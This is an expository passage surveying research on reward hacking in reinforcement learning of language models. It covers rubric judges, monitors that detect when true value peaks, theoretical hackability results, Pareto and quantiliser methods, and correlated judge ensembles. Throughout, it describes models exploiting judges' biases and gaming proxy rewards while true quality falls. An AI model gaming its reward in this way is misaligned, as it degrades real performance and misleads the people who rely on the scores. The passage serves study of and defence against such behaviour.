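Some faults are best fixed before reinforcement learning starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric then, while most other methods act during training.

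### Watching for a failed assumption

The proxy's own score usually keeps rising, so it can't warn that true value has started to fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 training steps with two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one that cost about 20 times as much. For a model with eight billion parameters, the training judge's score on medical questions climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The gap between the scores is weak evidence of a problem, because one judge may be stricter than the other. The opposite trends are better evidence, because a constant difference in strictness cannot make one score fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the trends could also diverge if the stronger judge's errors change as the model changes.

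Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that a model had just learned to satisfy, according to the training checker, and measured the share that three stronger judges unanimously rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with a weak checker, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

They also found a signal that doesn't require the panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the team measures how much less probable the model finds those answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training checker's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not indicate that training should stop earlier.

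A team can also test in advance whether its monitor detects a model exploiting a judge's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for this that plants known biases in the judge.

### The dispute over narrow tasks

Skalse and colleagues argue from Theorem 1 that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk being hacked. Suppose a designer writes a reward for washing dishes, and the true reward is human values in general. The two are equivalent only if the dishwashing reward also captures everything else people care about, so in practice they are hackable. Encoding such broad values may be intractable. They conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized", and therefore advise validating a learned policy before deployment.

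The second half of that quotation does not follow from the first. As they concede, a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. They add that people have usually avoided hacking in practice with some care, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the results.

How much harm a narrow reward can do depends on how much R varies among the policies available to the agent (derived here). A dishwasher that can only choose between wash programmes might do no worse than break some plates, however badly someone wrote its reward. A household robot with internet access and a credit card could do far more damage with the same reward. The argument about narrow tasks is therefore much more worrying for general agents than for machines with few options.

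Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that designers cannot capture their intent exactly in a reward, that training never satisfies the reward exactly, and that nobody can predict the point where further optimisation starts to reduce true value. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) review methods that limit how far a policy drifts from a trusted one. Designers use such limits because a proxy is reliable only near the behaviour on which people built and checked it. Wang, Tian and colleagues add that weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable reward.

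The argument by Maier and colleagues is strongest where harm is irreversible. Monitors like those above detect a peak only after training has passed it. This delay does little harm when the team can go back to a saved version, but an agent that acts in the world may have done the damage by then. Their claim that true value can fall without bound is weaker, because a finite environment limits the loss.

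Validation can also fail, because a team that keeps training until some version passes is selecting on the test, which turns the test into another proxy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds the effect for a system that picks the highest-scoring of K answers. If the scoring errors have standard deviation σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the chosen answer is overrated on average by at most σ√(2 log K), apart from any constant bias. For a team choosing among saved versions of a model, the bound is 2.1σ with ten versions and 3.0σ with a hundred (derived here). Scoring the chosen version again on fresh questions removes the error that came from the choice of questions, but not a systematic mistake in the test.

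### Imitation, constraints and quantilisers

Skalse and colleagues name imitation learning, constrained reinforcement learning, quantilisers and incentive management as alternatives to optimising a reward. Incentive management concerns what an agent would gain by influencing different parts of its surroundings.

Imitation needs no reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and both sets of visit counts are scaled to add up to 1. If moving a fraction ε of the imitator's visits would make its counts match the demonstrator's, its average reward per step is at most ε lower (derived here). But copying each action almost perfectly is not enough to keep ε small, because small differences can build up, as they did for the agent that became slightly more likely to leave a good state for ever. Imitation also gives no way to do better than the demonstrator, and supporters of learned rewards want them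 mainly to exceed human performance and cope with new situations.

Constraints let the agent go beyond the demonstrator, but the designer has to name everything that needs protection and set each limit carefully. Suppose the cleaning robot starts at (0.5, 0, 1), its proxy ignores the kitchen, and a constraint requires it to clean the kitchen at least half the time. Moving to (0.6, 0, 0.5) satisfies the constraint and raises the proxy from 0.5 to 0.6, but true value falls from 1.5 to 1.1. Setting the limit at the robot's current level of kitchen cleaning would have prevented this.

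An advantage of a quantiliser, which picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, is that only q varies for a single decision. The possible policies therefore form a curve, and Theorem 1 doesn't apply to them (derived here). A designer who can score a sample of decisions for true value can try a few values of q and stop where true value stops rising.

Developers of language models already combine some of these ideas. They usually train a model to imitate good answers and then improve it by reinforcement learning, often with a penalty for departing from the imitating model. In *GPDPO*, however, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained their models without the penalty.

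### How far the theory reaches language models

A language model fits the framework as a stochastic policy if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, so listing their visit counts is impossible.

Strictly speaking, Theorem 1 doesn't apply to any real language model (derived here). An open set of policies has as many dimensions as the whole policy space, which is far more than the number of parameters in a network. Adjusting eight billion parameters can produce a set of policies with at most eight billion dimensions. Maier and colleagues make the related point that networks can approximate a broad class of functions to any precision only in the limit of infinite size.

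This helps little, because the argument by directions works in any flat slice of the space that the model can fill. If training can freely vary the proportions of three kinds of answer to a prompt, the proxy must rank every mixture of the three correctly. Two policies are also enough to show that a proxy is hackable. Suppose the proxy adds 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a short one, while R counts only correctness. A model that works every problem out at length and is always right has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 1. A model that guesses briefly and is right one time in five has a proxy value of 1.2 and a true value of 0.2. In the runs by Li and colleagues, training on this sum produced answers about nine tokens long.

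The average score of sampled answers estimates P·η directly, so the designer can compare two versions of a model without visit counts. The designer can therefore apply the Pareto rule to saved versions, but sampling error makes the exact rule useless (derived here). With one answer to each of 1,000 questions and a yes-or-no criterion, the difference between two versions has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points. If the true scores on 20 independent criteria are unchanged, the chance that none appears to fall is about one in a million. The designer has to tolerate small apparent falls or require gains large enough to rule out chance.

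The training algorithm causes another mismatch. Most of these experiments use GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and rescales their rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation. If no answer in the group is correct, only the secondary reward varies, and Li and colleagues show that rescaling then cancels its weight, however small. They tested this with a deliberately flawed secondary reward, given for any final answer below zero and weighted at 0.1 against 0.9 for correctness. The larger of two models still solved 61.6% of problems within four attempts, but the smaller solved only 4.0%. Because the chosen weights don't describe what training improves, a test of the weighted sum can't predict the result of training.

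### Demanding improvement on several scores

Some recent methods apply Pareto dominance to single answers. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) ranks sampled attempts by dominance instead of by a weighted sum. Xu and colleagues look for pairs in which one answer dominates the other and train the model to favour the better one.

If training only moved probability from dominated answers to the answers that dominate them, no average score could fall, and the whole policy would improve in the Pareto sense (derived here). But real updates also change the probabilities of other answers, and Xu and colleagues add their dominance term to an ordinary update on the combined rewards, so the guarantee does not apply to their method.

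They tested the method on calling software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for longer reasoning. The smaller of their two models reached 65.0% accuracy, against 62.5% for a method that discards answers with conflicting scores. Ordering the pairs by total reward gave 61.8%, and requiring a gain on every reward, with no ties, gave 63.5%. The method also beat the discarding method by 0.8 to 2.0 points with the larger model and with a third reward. But each figure comes from one run on 597 questions, where sampling error alone is about two points. Ordinary training on the total reward reached 60.5% and showed no sign of collapse, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that dominance helps learning than that it prevents hacking.

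Dominance also becomes rare as the list of scores grows. If two answers each have a ½ chance of meeting any given criterion, independently of each other and of the other criteria, one dominates the other in about 11% of pairs with 10 criteria and 0.6% with 20 (derived here). Real criteria are correlated, which makes dominance more common, but long rubrics will still leave most pairs incomparable.

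Li and colleagues tried a simpler requirement, giving reward only to answers that satisfy both rewards. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved within four attempts. "Small" models have 1.7 billion parameters and "large" models have 4 billion.

| Training reward | Short answers, small | Short answers, large | Negative answers, small | Negative answers, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
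| None (starting model) | 14.0 | 7.6 | 14.0 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Sum of both | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Only if both hold | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.7 | 5.1 |
| Correctness, with a bonus if both hold | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

Requiring both made almost no difference to the runs with short answers. With the flawed reward for negative answers, it helped the small model but not the large one.

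This null result doesn't contradict the Pareto theorem, because "both at once" is a single proxy that gives no reward for a long correct answer. After training on it, 12.5% of the small model's answers were both short and correct, compared with 4.3% after training on correctness alone. But it solved far fewer problems, so replacing the correctness-trained model with it would lower average correctness and fail the Pareto rule.

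The bonus rule works much better, but it is still hackable (derived here). It gives ½ for a long correct answer, 1 for a short correct one and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always gives long correct answers has proxy value 0.5, while one that answers briefly and is right 60% of the time has 0.6. However, the proxy value is always between half the rate of correct answers and the full rate, so training that doesn't lower the proxy can at most halve that rate. The rule also requires deciding which reward should take priority. Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes the model least. This method picked correctness in every test, but they note that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

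A softer approach shifts weight towards whichever score is lagging. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. With fixed equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 in five steps of one run while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Across three benchmarks, one model's average accuracy was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with shifting weights. The shifting weights protected accuracy by giving up some of the easier rewards, with 70.2% compliance with the required format compared with 94.4% under fixed weights.

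Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's score late in training by up to 7 points, from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions the gain was at most 3 points, and one of the two settings gave the smallest model no gain. Scores still fell after their peak. For the largest model, they fell by 16 to 18 points on science, compared with 21.5 without the method. Random removal leaves the expected direction of training unchanged before GRPO's rescaling, so it should slow the exploitation of the rubric rather than stop it. When Li and colleagues tried the method with rewards for correct, short and negative answers, correctness still collapsed.

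### Judges that share a mistake

Using several judges for the same quality, as distinct from using several criteria, did not prevent late collapse in one experiment. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined judgement of several evaluators. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on school mathematics problems showed the same late collapse, improving at first and then declining while the reward kept rising.

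Afrin and Shihab explain how this can happen. If the errors of J judges have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging the judges reduces the error variance only as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than two.

A further proof shows that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates confident answers by the same amount, the scores are exactly what they would be if confident answers really were that much better. Requiring every judge's score to rise doesn't help, because a more confident tone raises them all. The team needs evidence from outside the panel, preferably from two sources that work differently, such as an exact checker and a judge not used in training.

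Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for shared mistakes in the answers themselves. During training, a language model reads sampled answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered results on external benchmarks, while adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better results. However, a habit favoured by both the reward model and the model that writes the penalties would go unpunished.
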